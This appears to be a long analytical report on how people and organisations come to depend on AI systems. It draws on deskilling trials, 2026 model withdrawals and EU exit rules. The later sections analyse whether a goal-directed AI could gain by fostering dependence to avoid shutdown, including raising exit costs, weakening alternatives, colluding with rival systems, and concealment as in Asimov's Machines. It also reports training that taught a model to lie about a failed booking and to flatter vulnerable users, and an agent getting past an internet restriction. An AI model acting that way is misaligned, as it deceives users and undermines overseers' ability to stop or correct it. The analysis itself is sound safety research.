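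Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. If the same were true of the insurer's assessors, the first weeks without AI would be the worst, and they might regain their judgement with practice. But the software had not measurably helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so perhaps they had never relied on it much.

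Learning with AI might even improve people's skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, too few to settle the question.

### Learning to code, and giving up on fractions

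Trials with programmers and students are easier to interpret because the researchers randomised who got AI. But most of these trials measure how well people learn, so they are more relevant to the insurer's recruits than to its experienced assessors.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on practice and skill, reports the results of a trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. The developers who used AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation.

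Shen and Tamkin also studied recordings of the developers' screens. Developers who left the work to the AI tended to learn less than those who stayed engaged with the task. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so the ones who delegated may have been less interested from the start. Because the library was new to them, the trial cannot show that developers forget what they already know. It also covered only one task, so it cannot show the effects of using AI at work for years.

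Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger trials, with 1,222 participants in all. In the first, Americans recruited online worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

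The first trial had a flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions at all could pass by copying the AI's answers, so that group may have kept more weak participants. A second trial, with 585 people in the final sample, selected them by an easy test before the AI appeared. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. The gap was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first trial, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

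In the second trial, most people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. This difference may reflect who chose to ask for hints rather than a benefit of asking for them. People who were offered AI but said they had not used it solved 89%, far more than people who were never offered it. Both groups had worked unaided, so those who declined the AI probably differed in some way that the easy test had not detected.

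These effects appeared after 10 to 15 minutes. That is long enough to make somebody less willing to struggle with the next problem, especially when, as here, there was no reward for getting it right. But it is too short to show that the person has lost the ability to do fractions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise notes that neither the Liu trial nor the Shen and Tamkin trial establishes durable skill loss on its own.

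*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares experiments on AI and learning, describes another recent trial by Contractor and Reyes, supervised and with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when the assistant was taken away.

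Across these trials, AI tends to do less harm when it explains than when it supplies the answer. Most of the evidence comes from people who chose how to use it, which raises the problem described earlier. A 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics is more convincing because the researchers decided what kind of help pupils got. Unrestricted AI improved pupils' practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A version that guided them through problems avoided much of this harm. The insurer could likewise train recruits with AI that guides them, though claims would take longer to settle if the system withheld answers.

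### Three withdrawals in 2026

Whether an organisation can stop using an AI system depends only partly on its people's skills. When it loses the system, it also finds out how much of its software relied on that system and whether anything else can do the work. Governments and companies withdrew AI systems several times in 2026, but none of these cases is a clean test of how hard such reliance is to reverse.

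The most abrupt case was the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of cybersecurity partners. On Friday the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off access for everyone.

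The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports an 18-day interruption, measured to the end of the controls, while other accounts report 19 days, measured to the model's return. Some approved American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

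Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* quotes Anthropic's objection to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure counts the people who could use Fable 5 and is weak evidence of how many depended on it. The model had been out for three days, so nobody had had time to dismiss staff or forget a skill because of it. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, and anyone who had switched to Fable 5 could go back to what they had used before. Anthropic gives no figures for how many customers did this, how many went to another company, or how much work they lost.

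Even a short suspension can be complicated for a company that has built a model into its own software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the controls might apply to internal tools and autonomous agents as well as to people who logged in directly. A company might have to trace every program that passed requests to the model.

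The service users got back was also not quite the one they had lost. Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which by its own account blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. The testing group BridgeMind reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, but this had not been independently verified when IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported it. Anthropic also planned to charge subscribers separately for Fable 5 from 8 July. After complaints it postponed this until 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Customers who wait out a suspension therefore cannot count on getting the same service back at the same price.

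The US Defense Department had used Claude for much longer, so its case could reveal more about replacement. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out, presumably because officials did not expect replacement to be easy. But the deadline does not show how long replacement took or what work suffered. Anthropic also challenged the government in court, which gave the department a reason to wait before replacing Claude.

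In September 2026, after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI itself decided to pause other training, evaluation and tool use (such as running programs or searching the web) by its most capable models. The Associated Press described the decision as a pause in training OpenAI's latest models. The pause therefore tests whether a developer can tolerate interrupting its own research, which may be expensive even if customers notice nothing. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in additional safeguards.

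### Keeping a way out

The simplest way for an organisation to prepare for losing an AI system is to keep a fallback, such as a second supplier or an older program that can do the most urgent work. Fable 5's users had Anthropic's older models, but these would not have helped if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models or the company had gone bankrupt. A second supplier gives better protection, but both suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company and fail together. The insurer would also have to pay for a system it hardly used and keep its software compatible with both.

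Retaining skilled staff costs more. Twenty extra assessors at €60,000 a year each would cost the insurer €6 million over five years. If they halved the exit cost, they would save the insurer €4 million, but only if it left. On those figures, the insurer is better off without them. They would be more valuable in a sudden failure, when 40 assessors could settle 800 claims a week instead of 400. After ten weeks, the backlog would be 12,000 households instead of 16,000. But much of that benefit would go to the households, so the insurer may decide not to pay for it.

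The staff also need to practise, and nobody knows how much is enough. In the Polish study, doctors did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations without AI, and their detection rate fell anyway. If the fall was real, doing nearly half the work unaided was not enough to prevent it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers how doctors gain and maintain the competence to benefit from AI tools. That is not quite the same as remaining good without them, so a hospital that wants its doctors to have both skills may have to test them with and without AI.

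Rehearsals can show whether the fallback and the staff work together. The insurer could disconnect its AI system for one day each month and have the assessors handle claims without it. If 400 claims arrived that day and the 20 assessors could settle 80 between them, about 320 would have to wait. A rehearsal might also uncover a forgotten program that relies on the system, the sort of connection Greenberg Traurig's clients had to look for. But managers will naturally choose a quiet day, and a single day reveals little about the tenth week of a real failure.

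Since some of the harm from an insurer being unprepared falls on others, a legislator may require preparation. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required it of banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that buys computing services for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy in case the supplier fails or its service gets worse. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and work to them, and test and review the plan. It should be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients.

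If the insurer were in the EU, its claims system would probably fall under these rules, and its directors would have had to consider the lack of assessors long before they wanted to leave. Planning and testing take staff time, which is harder for a small firm to spare. A plan may also name an alternative that could not take on the work at short notice, particularly if many firms turned to it in the same week. The rules cover only finance, so they would not help the colonoscopy centres.

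The EU's Data Act covers customers of cloud services in any industry and can cover AI software rented through the cloud. Since September 2025, suppliers have had to help customers switch. A supplier can demand no more than two months' notice, and it must normally complete the move within 30 days after that, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching, although suppliers could recover some of the cost by raising prices for everyone.

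These rules deal mainly with moving data. The insurer could take its claims records but not the supplier's trade secrets, and a new system might judge the same records differently. Thirty days is also much shorter than the nine months the insurer would need to hire and train assessors. The right to an orderly move also depends on the old supplier being able to provide the service until the move is finished, which Anthropic could not do with Fable 5 once the government's order took effect.

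## Does a goal-directed system have reason to keep people dependent?

The insurer's exit costs rose from €500,000 to €8 million although its AI system did nothing to raise them. A goal-directed system might raise such costs deliberately, because customers who cannot afford to leave will go on paying for its chips and electricity. The argument that it has reason to do so rests on five premises:

1. Running for longer helps the system achieve its goal.
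2. To keep running, the system needs supplies that people can withhold.
3. People are less likely to withhold those supplies if they would lose more by stopping the system.
4. The system can affect how much they would lose.
5. Raising their loss serves the system's goal better than anything else it could do instead.

If the first four premises hold, the system has an instrumental incentive to make people more dependent, meaning it has reason to do so because their dependence serves a further goal. The last premise is much harder to satisfy, since the system might do better by improving its work or by finding a way to run without people.

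The argument does not assume that the system is conscious or hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise think continued operation could become useful to a system that does not value it for its own sake, but they add that this depends on the system and its constraints.

### From the system's action to its power supply

Researchers can check the first four premises by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which each arrow means that one thing affects another. The diagram for this argument is a single line:

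system's action → people's dependence → continued supply → achievement of the system's goal

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) gives an exact test for whether a system gains by influencing something in such a diagram. For people's dependence, the test is to imagine that the system takes its best action, but dependence is what some other action would have made it. The best action's other direct effects stay the same. If the system would then expect to do better or worse, it has an instrumental control incentive on people's dependence. This can happen only if a path of arrows runs from the action through dependence to the goal.

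Removing any arrow removes the incentive. The office assistant that only completes each request as it arrives has no incentive, because the firm's dependence does not further its goal. An assistant that would gain from dependence but cannot affect it has none either. An older definition also counted things that a system would gain from changing but cannot change. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises that definition for overstating what shapes a system's behaviour. The paper uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for effects that a system may have without intending them.

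*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a program that recommends posts and earns a reward when a user clicks on them. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the program has an incentive to change those opinions. A designer can remove this incentive by rewarding the program for the clicks it would get if the user's opinions stayed the same. The posts may still change opinions, but the program no longer gains from the change. A designer could treat dependence similarly, by rewarding an assistant for the quality of each answer and never for a renewed subscription.

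The diagram shows whether an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also point out that a system may not act on an incentive, perhaps because its training was too short for it to learn how. They expect that incentives to influence people will be more common where influence takes little effort, and note that planning over a long period gives a system more opportunities. Drawing the right diagram can also be difficult, because it is often unclear which things to include and which arrows to draw.

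### What dependence is worth to the system

An invented example, not taken from these papers, can show how strong the incentive might be. Suppose people stop a system if the harm they expect from it exceeds what they would lose by stopping. If they would lose 40 by stopping, and their estimate of the harm is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, they let the system continue 40% of the time.

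The system now finds a way to raise their loss from 40 to 60, so they let it continue 60% of the time. If continuing is worth 50 to the system, the extra 20 percentage points are worth 10:

gain to the system = (60% − 40%) × 50 = 10

A system that depended less on people would gain less from their dependence on it. Suppose it had enough robots and solar panels to keep 90% of the value of running after people stopped supplying it. It would lose only 5 if they stopped, so the same rise in their dependence would be worth 1.

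People may also discover what the system has done and expect more harm from it in future. If discovery raises their estimate of the harm by 20, they will continue only if their original estimate was below 40. The chance of continuing then returns to 40%, so the system gains nothing.

### Fostered dependence and plain usefulness

A system can raise what people would lose by stopping it if it improves its own service. It can also worsen their alternatives or raise their exit costs, which is fostered dependence. The system in the example gains 10 in each case, but people do not:

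| What the system does | Chance that people continue | Change for the system | Average change for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own service better by 20 | 40% → 60% | +10 | +10 |
| Makes people's alternative worse by 20 | 40% → 60% | +10 | −10 |

At the start, the service is worth 40 more than the alternative, so people continue only when they expect less than 40 of harm. The harm they expect in those cases averages 20, which leaves them 20 better off. Since this happens 40% of the time, the system is worth 8 to them on average. If the service improves by 20, they continue 60% of the time and are 30 better off when they do, so the average rises to 18. If the alternative gets worse by 20 instead, they gain the same 18 but lose 20 whether they stay or leave. This leaves them at −2, which is 10 less than they started with.

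A system with no concern for people would either improve its service or foster dependence, whichever took fewer resources. If both took the same resources, a partly aligned system would prefer to improve its service, because its goal includes some of what people gain or lose. A system that cared about people's gains and losses as much as its own would see no value in fostering dependence, because people would lose 10 for the 10 it gained.

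In real cases the two methods are harder to tell apart. The insurer's system gave useful service, but the insurer's alternative also got worse because the insurer let 80 assessors go. One way to test whether a system is fostering dependence on purpose is to see if it would behave the same way when its behaviour did not affect people's ability to leave. Suppose a system keeps a firm's records in an unusual format. Its developers could test it in a copy of the firm where another program always holds a readable version of the records. If the system then switches to an ordinary format, it was probably using the unusual one to make leaving difficult.

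Carroll and colleagues suggest that tests like this could help measure a system's intent. They draw on work by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. However, a capable system might recognise the copy as a test. The test also doesn't measure harm, because a system can ruin people's alternatives without trying to.

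### Short goals, limited goals and indifference

The argument depends heavily on the system's goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, on why even a simple goal gives a robot reason to avoid shutdown: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But fetching coffee takes a few minutes, and making an office dependent on the robot might take a year, so the robot would finish its task long before that dependence could protect it from shutdown.

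Even when a goal has no end date, whether a system has reason to foster dependence depends on how much it values later gains. Suppose that fostering dependence loses a system 1 unit of value today and gains it 10 units a year later. If the system values each month 10% less than the month before, that gain is worth about 2.8 units today, so the system has reason to foster dependence. If it values each month 20% less, the gain is worth only about 0.7 units, so it would do better to leave people's alternatives alone.

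A limited goal can still take a long time to pursue. A system that only has to keep one greenhouse at 20°C has no use for a second greenhouse, but it may need electricity for decades. It would still gain from having an owner who could not manage without it, though less than a system that could always use more time. However, a system might lose nothing by being replaced if its successor would pursue the same goal equally well.

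Another objection is that designers could make a system indifferent to shutdown. In 2015, Soares and colleagues studied how to change a system's goal so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot with no preference between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. A system that gains nothing by continuing to run would also gain nothing from people's dependence. The indifference would have to extend beyond the off switch, though, because an unpaid electricity bill or a cancelled contract can also stop a system. An indifferent system would also have no reason to preserve people's alternatives to it, so it could still weaken those alternatives by accident.

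Training might also produce a goal that the designers did not choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies systems that learn what people want from their choices. People often choose things as a means to something else. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may eat them for her health. A system that mistakes the means for the end may pursue vegetables for their own sake.

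The paper shows how badly this can turn out with a model of a traveller who must pass through an unpleasant waypoint to reach a valuable destination, and then faces a long journey before trying again. Suppose the waypoint is worth −1, the destination is worth 100, and a full round takes 100 steps. Repeating the round yields an average of 0.99 per step. But if the system wrongly believes that the waypoint is worth 5, it expects 5 per step from staying there forever, which is much more than it expects from travelling. If it stays, people get −1 per step.

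Continued operation might become such a waypoint. People want an assistant to be available tomorrow because they will have work for it, and a system trained on their choices might learn to value availability for its own sake. The premise that running serves the goal could then be true even of a system built for short tasks. Marklund and colleagues do not test this case, and their result holds only where valuable outcomes are rare and the means to them are easy to repeat.

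### Rivals, backlash and helpless people

A rival AI that could take over the work also weakens the argument. If people would lose only 5 by switching to the rival, they would lose only 5 by stopping the first system, however bad they became at doing the work themselves. They would therefore let the first system continue just 5% of the time.

To protect itself from being replaced by a rival, a system would have to make the rival harder to use, for example by keeping records that the rival could not read. It might also agree with the rival that neither would replace the other. This agreement would be fragile if the rival had a different goal, because the rival would gain by taking over the work. Two copies of the same system might cooperate more easily.

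The people who depend on a system may also have little control over the resources it needs. Patients might be unable to do without a medical AI, while the company that sells it electricity doesn't use it. The patients' dependence protects the system only if they can influence that company or the government that regulates it.

In the example, backlash cancelled the gain when discovery added 20 to the harm that people expected. If discovery added 40 instead, people would continue only 20% of the time, and the system would lose 10 compared with doing nothing. Fostering dependence would then benefit the system only if the chance of discovery was below one half. But backlash is less effective against a very large increase in dependence. If the system raised people's loss from 40 to 100, they would still continue 60% of the time after a discovery that added 40, and the system would still gain 10.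 People therefore have good reason to look for growing dependence early, before the loss from stopping is too large for them to act on what they find.

Making people helpless could also damage the system, because helpless people cannot repair pumps or run chip factories. The original system had a 40% chance of continuing, and continuing was worth 50, so the expected value was 20. If people's loss of skill reduced the value of continuing to 30, a 60% chance of continuing would be worth only 18. Raising the chance to 60% would leave the system worse off if doing so reduced the value of continuing by more than a third.

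A system might protect the human skills it relies on by making its customers helpless while keeping its technicians skilled. But it would have to know which skills it needed, and much of what chip makers know is not written down. The engineers it will need in 20 years are also students today, and they may be learning with the same AI as everyone else.

The incentive to keep people dependent is therefore strongest for a system that has a distant goal, still needs people, has no close rival, and can make itself harder to leave without anyone noticing. Even then, the system has reason to foster dependence only if that serves its goal better than improving its work, which nobody would punish.

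### What the off-switch game leaves fixed

The argument may seem to conflict with a well-known result about why a robot might let people switch it off. In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that may help or harm a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide. The robot's goal is to do what is good for her, but only she knows whether the action is good.

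Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action would benefit her by 100 and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 100. If the robot acts at once, she gains 20 on average. If it switches itself off, she gains nothing. If it waits, she allows the action only when it is good for her, so she gains 60 on average, which makes waiting the best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse for such a robot than its other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

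But the robot can't change the person's payoffs. Chance has already determined what the robot's action is worth to her, and switching the robot off always gives her 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, models the action's value as a choice by "Nature", the usual name in game theory for a move that no player controls. The game therefore omits the premise that a system can affect what people would lose by stopping it.

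Suppose the robot could first ensure that switching it off would leave her 150 worse off. She would then allow the action even when it left her 100 worse off, and her average gain would fall from 60 to 20. A robot that wanted what was good for her would have no reason to do this. But a robot that cared only about running, and valued it at 50, would raise its expected value from 30 to 50, because she would always let it run. The reassuring result depends on the robot wanting what is good for her, and giving people an off switch doesn't guarantee that it does.

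Dependence also makes the person's choice less informative. In the original game, the robot can conclude that an action is good if she allows it. Once she would lose 150 by switching the robot off, she allows good and bad actions alike. Even a robot that aims to help her could then mistake her dependence for approval.

The robot may have another reason not to wait if the person makes poor decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school alone, and think it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. A well-meaning system that thought adults were little better than toddlers at making decisions might try to make itself impossible to stop, for what it believed was their own good.

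### Asimov's benevolent Machines

Isaac Asimov wrote about such systems in "The Evitable Conflict", a short story published in Astounding Science Fiction in June 1950. In the story, set in 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. They begin to make small errors that harm people connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that members of the Society are disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them.

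Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines must not allow humanity to come to harm, and they have concluded that humanity now needs them for its peace and prosperity. They therefore do a little harm to a few opponents so they can keep helping everyone else, and they hide this to avoid anger and resistance.

The Machines keep themselves running to protect the people who already depend on them, not out of selfishness. But they then weaken the movement that might have found another way to run the economy, which makes people even more dependent. A system that cares about people can therefore still foster dependence if it is confident that they cannot do without it.

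Whether the Machines do wrong depends partly on whether they are right that peace would collapse without them. If they are, ruining a few careers might seem justified. But people cannot check this once the Machines have hidden their reasons and removed their critics from positions of influence. Byerley is at first horrified, but Calvin is not troubled, because she thinks humanity has always been at the mercy of economic forces.

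### Other ways to become less vulnerable

Fostering dependence is only one way for a system to deal with people's power over it. The four ways in which Emerson thought an unequal relation can move back towards balance change either what one party wants or where else it can get it. If people are the stronger party, these "balancing operations" give a system the following options:

| Change in the relation | What the system could do |
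|---|---|
| The weaker party wants less | Use less electricity, or stop valuing its own survival |
| The weaker party finds another source | Find other suppliers, or get robots to do their work |
| The stronger party wants more | Offer better service, or flatter people |
| The stronger party loses its other sources | Weaken people's skills, or join forces with rival systems |

Better service belongs in the third row. Emerson associated this row with giving status to the stronger party, and noted that prestige is easy to give and valuable to receive. A system could have the same reason to flatter people. Flattery does not improve their work, but it may make them want to spend more time with the system.

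Most fostered dependence falls in the last row. Emerson's own example was the organisation of labour, where an employer can easily replace one worker who refuses a pay cut but not a whole workforce that refuses together. If AI systems all refused to replace one another, people would be in the same position as that employer.

A system can gain far more by finding another source of what people provide than by making people more dependent on it. In the invented example, the original system's 40% chance of continuing gives it an expected payoff of 20. If it becomes 90% independent, it gets 50 when people let it continue and 45 when they don't, or 47 on average. This is a gain of 27, compared with 10 from making people more dependent. A system that could easily learn to survive alone would have little reason to keep people dependent.

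But building an independent industrial base could take many years, and people could stop the system in the meantime. To protect itself until it no longer needed people, the system might encourage them to depend on it. They would still depend on it after it had stopped depending on them, and it would then lose little if they withdrew their help.

Emerson distinguished these four operations from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that obeying hurts less. A system that came to like the tasks people gave it would be an example. It would obey more willingly but need people just as much, so they could still make demands it did not like.

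When a system becomes the stronger party, people can use the same four operations: want less of what it does, find another supplier, make it need them more, or act together. Emerson described home builders who all rely on one lender and are ready to welcome a new lender. The insurer would probably welcome a new AI supplier for the same reason.

### States that made their partners dependent

States were trying to profit from other people's dependence long before machines could. The economist Albert Hirschman studied how they do it in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). According to UC Press, Hirschman uses economic theory to work out which policies make trade most effective as an instrument of power, then compares them with Germany's then-recent trading methods.

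*Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* summarises Hirschman's main idea, the "influence effect". A dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself, and can then win concessions by threatening to interrupt it. This resembles the argument about AI, with a government in place of the system. The government has a goal, its partners can withhold something it wants, and it can change what they would lose by withholding it.

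Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to build up stocks and favour reliable partners, so that others have less influence over it. Eichengreen thinks this explains how countries react when someone tries to exploit their dependence. In 2023 Italy left China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of loans and construction projects, because it was uneasy about depending on Chinese money. Russia and China have developed alternatives to the Western payment system, and about 1,700 banks now take part in the Chinese one directly or indirectly.

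Italy's decision does not fit well with the premise that people are less likely to withhold supplies when they would lose more by doing so. Dependence meant that Italy would lose more by leaving, but it also gave Italy a reason to leave before the potential loss grew. The premise is more likely to hold for people who already have too much to lose by leaving than for people who can see the potential loss growing. Some targets can also retaliate, as China did with restrictions on critical minerals when the United States imposed tariffs and export controls. Eichengreen says Hirschman paid little attention to retaliation because Germany was so much more powerful than its smaller partners.

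The German case may be weaker than Hirschman thought. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used archival records of foreign exchange balances from 1938 to 1940 to test whether Germany had exploited smaller countries through trade. He found that trade policy alone had only a small effect, and that massive exploitation generally began with military occupation. These records show how much Germany took from its partners, but not directly how much political influence it had over them. Even so, they suggest that a state may gain less from its partners' dependence than theory predicts, at least until it can also use force.

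Ritschl also found that south-eastern Europe had earlier come to depend on Germany partly because the region's trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. The region had lost an alternative, as the home builder did when the second bank closed. An AI system could likewise become indispensable because a rival company went bankrupt.

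## Dependence that nobody plans: business models and training

An AI system can become hard to give up even if it has no goals. This can happen because a competitor goes bankrupt, because of how its maker prices it, or because its training method rewards whatever brings people back. The people who set the prices or choose the training method may not intend to make anyone dependent.

### Cheap first contracts and expensive renewals

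Economists call the cost of moving from one seller to another a switching cost. It is the exit cost of a customer who moves to a similar supplier instead of going back to doing the work itself. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to investments specific to one seller that the customer would have to repeat for the next, such as learning to use the seller's software.

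Suppose two AI suppliers could each serve the insurer for €1 million per contract, and moving from one to the other would cost the insurer €600,000. When the first contract ends, the supplier that holds it can charge almost €1.6 million for the second, because a rival's offer of €1 million would really cost the insurer €1.6 million. Both suppliers can see this coming, so each will accept a loss on the first contract in order to win the second. Competition pushes the first price down to about €400,000:

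total for two contracts = €400,000 + €1,600,000 = €2,000,000

The insurer would have paid the same total if moving had cost nothing. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) call the pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this field. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharge.

Farrell and Klemperer think things usually turn out worse than that. One reason is that the low first price misleads buyers. Klemperer's example is a printer that costs little but needs expensive ink, so people buy a bigger printer than they need and then print too little. The insurer could make a similar mistake. If assessors could do the same work for €900,000 per contract, they would be cheaper than AI at an average of €1 million. But if the insurer looked only at the first price, it would let them go and have no assessors left when the price quadrupled.

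Suppliers may also keep some of their later profit rather than give it all up in discounts to win customers. A supplier that wins no customers now can still expect to win a few of its rival's later, so it has less reason to compete for every contract. Buyers are less attracted by a discount they expect to end, which gives suppliers less reason to offer one. Once the insurer has signed, its supplier gains from making it harder to switch. Raising the switching cost from €600,000 to €900,000 would let the supplier charge another €300,000. Klemperer mentions Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other manufacturers' blades would not fit.

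He concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets that switching costs raise profits, although a small amount of laboratory evidence suggests they do.

Customers can also keep one another from switching suppliers. Suppose the region's roofers and builders send their estimates through the insurer's AI supplier because most insurers use it. Each insurer that joins makes the service more useful to the others, which is called a network effect. The insurers might all prefer a newer supplier if they could move together, but none wants to be the first to lose contact with the roofers. Farrell and Klemperer call this a collective switching cost. It can grow even if the supplier never raises its prices or changes a file format.

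### Where competition weakens the hold

A supplier with many captive customers can be vulnerable to a newcomer. If it must charge everyone the same price, it gains more by keeping that price high for existing customers than by cutting it to attract new ones. The newcomer can then charge less and win people who have no supplier yet. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to shrink large market shares. It does little for customers who are already locked in, because a newcomer would have to pay or persuade them to switch.

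In a fast-growing market, suppliers have more reason to keep prices low, because there are many new customers to win. Low prices for AI during a boom are therefore weak evidence that prices will stay low when growth slows.

There is little direct evidence of bargain-then-ripoff pricing in AI products. Anthropic's plan to charge subscribers separately for Fable 5 is not a clear case of raising prices on customers who are already locked in, because subscribers had not had the model long enough to depend on it.

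Saved conversations are a more plausible source of switching costs, since an assistant that remembers a year of someone's work has an advantage over one that starts from nothing. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested part of this idea in a four-week trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They randomly chose which participants' chatbots could draw on earlier conversations. Participants with these chatbots found them no more engaging, likeable or helpful than other participants found theirs. But a month may be too short to build a history worth keeping, and many people use an assistant for work that depends more on its memory than a short daily chat does.

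Businesses seem to have switching costs, even between two models from the same company. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations whose work relies on an older model keep using it for a limited period while they adapt.

Many private users leave easily. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Of the 439 who answered the second time, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. The 743 who didn't answer may have been more or less likely to stop, so the share who stopped, about a quarter, is only a rough estimate. Companies that lose customers at anything like this rate have a strong reason to look for ways to keep them.

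### Training on approval

Language models first learn from large collections of text. Developers then train them further on judgements of their replies by paid raters, other models, or users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. This training can give a model habits that nobody chose.

Suppose half of a model's replies are flattering and half are frank, and that users approve of 60% of the flattering ones and 50% of the frank ones. The developer retrains the model to imitate only the replies that users approved of, and repeats this several times. The ratio of flattering to frank replies then grows by a fifth in each round:

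ratio of flattering to frank replies after *n* rounds = (0.6 / 0.5)ⁿ = 1.2ⁿ

After one round, about 55% of replies are flattering, and after ten rounds, 86% are. Real training methods are more complicated, but in them too a small difference in approval can produce a large difference in behaviour. This does not require the model to predict that its users will exist tomorrow. If the developer counted return visits instead of approval, the same process would favour any reply that brought people back, including one that left them less able to manage alone.

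Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed early on that training on user feedback can teach a model to deceive users and encourage harmful behavior. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to be safe, and trained it on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users tempted by drugs or violence liked replies that encouraged them, and the model learned to give such replies.

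Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated patients in the therapy setting easy to win over in this way. The model still learned to recognise these patients and encouraged only them, while treating the others properly. The instructions for creating them described somebody gullible or "overdependent on the chatbot therapist". People who already rely on a chatbot might therefore be the ones whose approval makes it behave worse, but the researchers built this link into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show that it holds for real users.

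The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the model replaced lies with subtler attempts to talk the user out of the trip.

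These results concern approval during conversations of one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the model noticeably more harmful. They did not train on return visits over weeks, which would be a closer test of whether training can foster dependence.

### What real users approve of

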